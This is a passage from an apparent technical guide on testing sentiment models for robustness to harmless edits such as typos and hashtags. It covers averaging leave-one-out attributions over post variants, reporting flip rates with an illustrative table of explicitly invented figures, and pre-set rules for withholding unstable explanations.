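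The variants to be averaged should include only edits that belong in an invariance test, because removing capitals or exclamation marks would dilute the emphasis. Even suitable edits can bias the result if typos usually push predictions towards neutral. The tester should therefore check accuracy and flip rates for the whole averaged system, using edits that the system doesn't use to make its own variants.

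Attributions can be averaged in the same way, provided that the software matches each word across the versions. For leave-one-out, the average importance of word w is

mean of [ f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ without w) ] = F(x) − F(x without w)

where the xᵢ are the versions of the post and F is the average score over them. The averaged explanation is therefore exactly the leave-one-out explanation of the averaged prediction. It may not be a good explanation of a label that came from a single run, so a product should average both the prediction and the explanation or neither. Five versions of a 20-word post need 105 model runs instead of 21.

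Averaged attributions usually vary less whether or not they are faithful. Before showing them to users, a team should delete and replace the top words in all the versions and check that the averaged margin falls.

### What to report

A report on a sentiment model needs enough detail for others to repeat the test and distinguish fragile predictions from fragile explanations. The entries in this example are invented.

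| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Text preparation | User names and links replaced; runs of a letter limited to three |
| Posts and edits | 1,000 random posts from the platform; one edit of each type per post, made by a published script |
| Labels changed by a typo | 6.0% |
| Labels changed by an added link | 2.1% |
| Labels changed by an irrelevant hashtag | 7.4% |
| Median shift in margin after a typo | 0.3, against a typical margin of 2.1 |
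| Scores that capitals moved the wrong way | 3.5% |
| Labels changed when unedited posts ran twice | 0.4% |
| Top word changed by a typo, label unchanged | 19% of 940 posts |
| Top word changed when the explanation ran twice on the same text | 6% |
| Explanations withheld | 24% |

Separate flip rates show that hashtags are this model's main weakness, which a single average of 5.2 per cent would not reveal. The repeat runs show that very little of the typo flip rate comes from the system's own variation. Changes to capitals need a separate measure because a resulting change in the score may be correct.

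Explanation stability should be measured only on posts whose label stayed the same, since a new label often needs a new explanation. The report must also give the number of remaining posts, here 940. The 60 posts whose labels flipped were probably among the most fragile, so a model that flips more labels could appear to have steadier explanations only because more of its fragile posts are excluded.

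The rule for withholding an explanation should be fixed before the test. A reasonable rule withholds it if any of these is true:

- The top word changes when the explanation method runs again on the same text.
- The top word changes in more than one of five harmless versions of the post.
- Neither deleting nor replacing the top word lowers the margin by a minimum amount set in advance.

The last condition will also withhold some correct explanations when two words can each support the label alone, unless the tester removes both words together. Marjanović and colleagues' results on tweets showed that low confidence in the prediction isn't a good substitute for these checks.

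When the system withholds an explanation, it can still show the label with a note that no reliable explanation is available. If a platform owes the writer a reason for hiding a post, a person should review that post.
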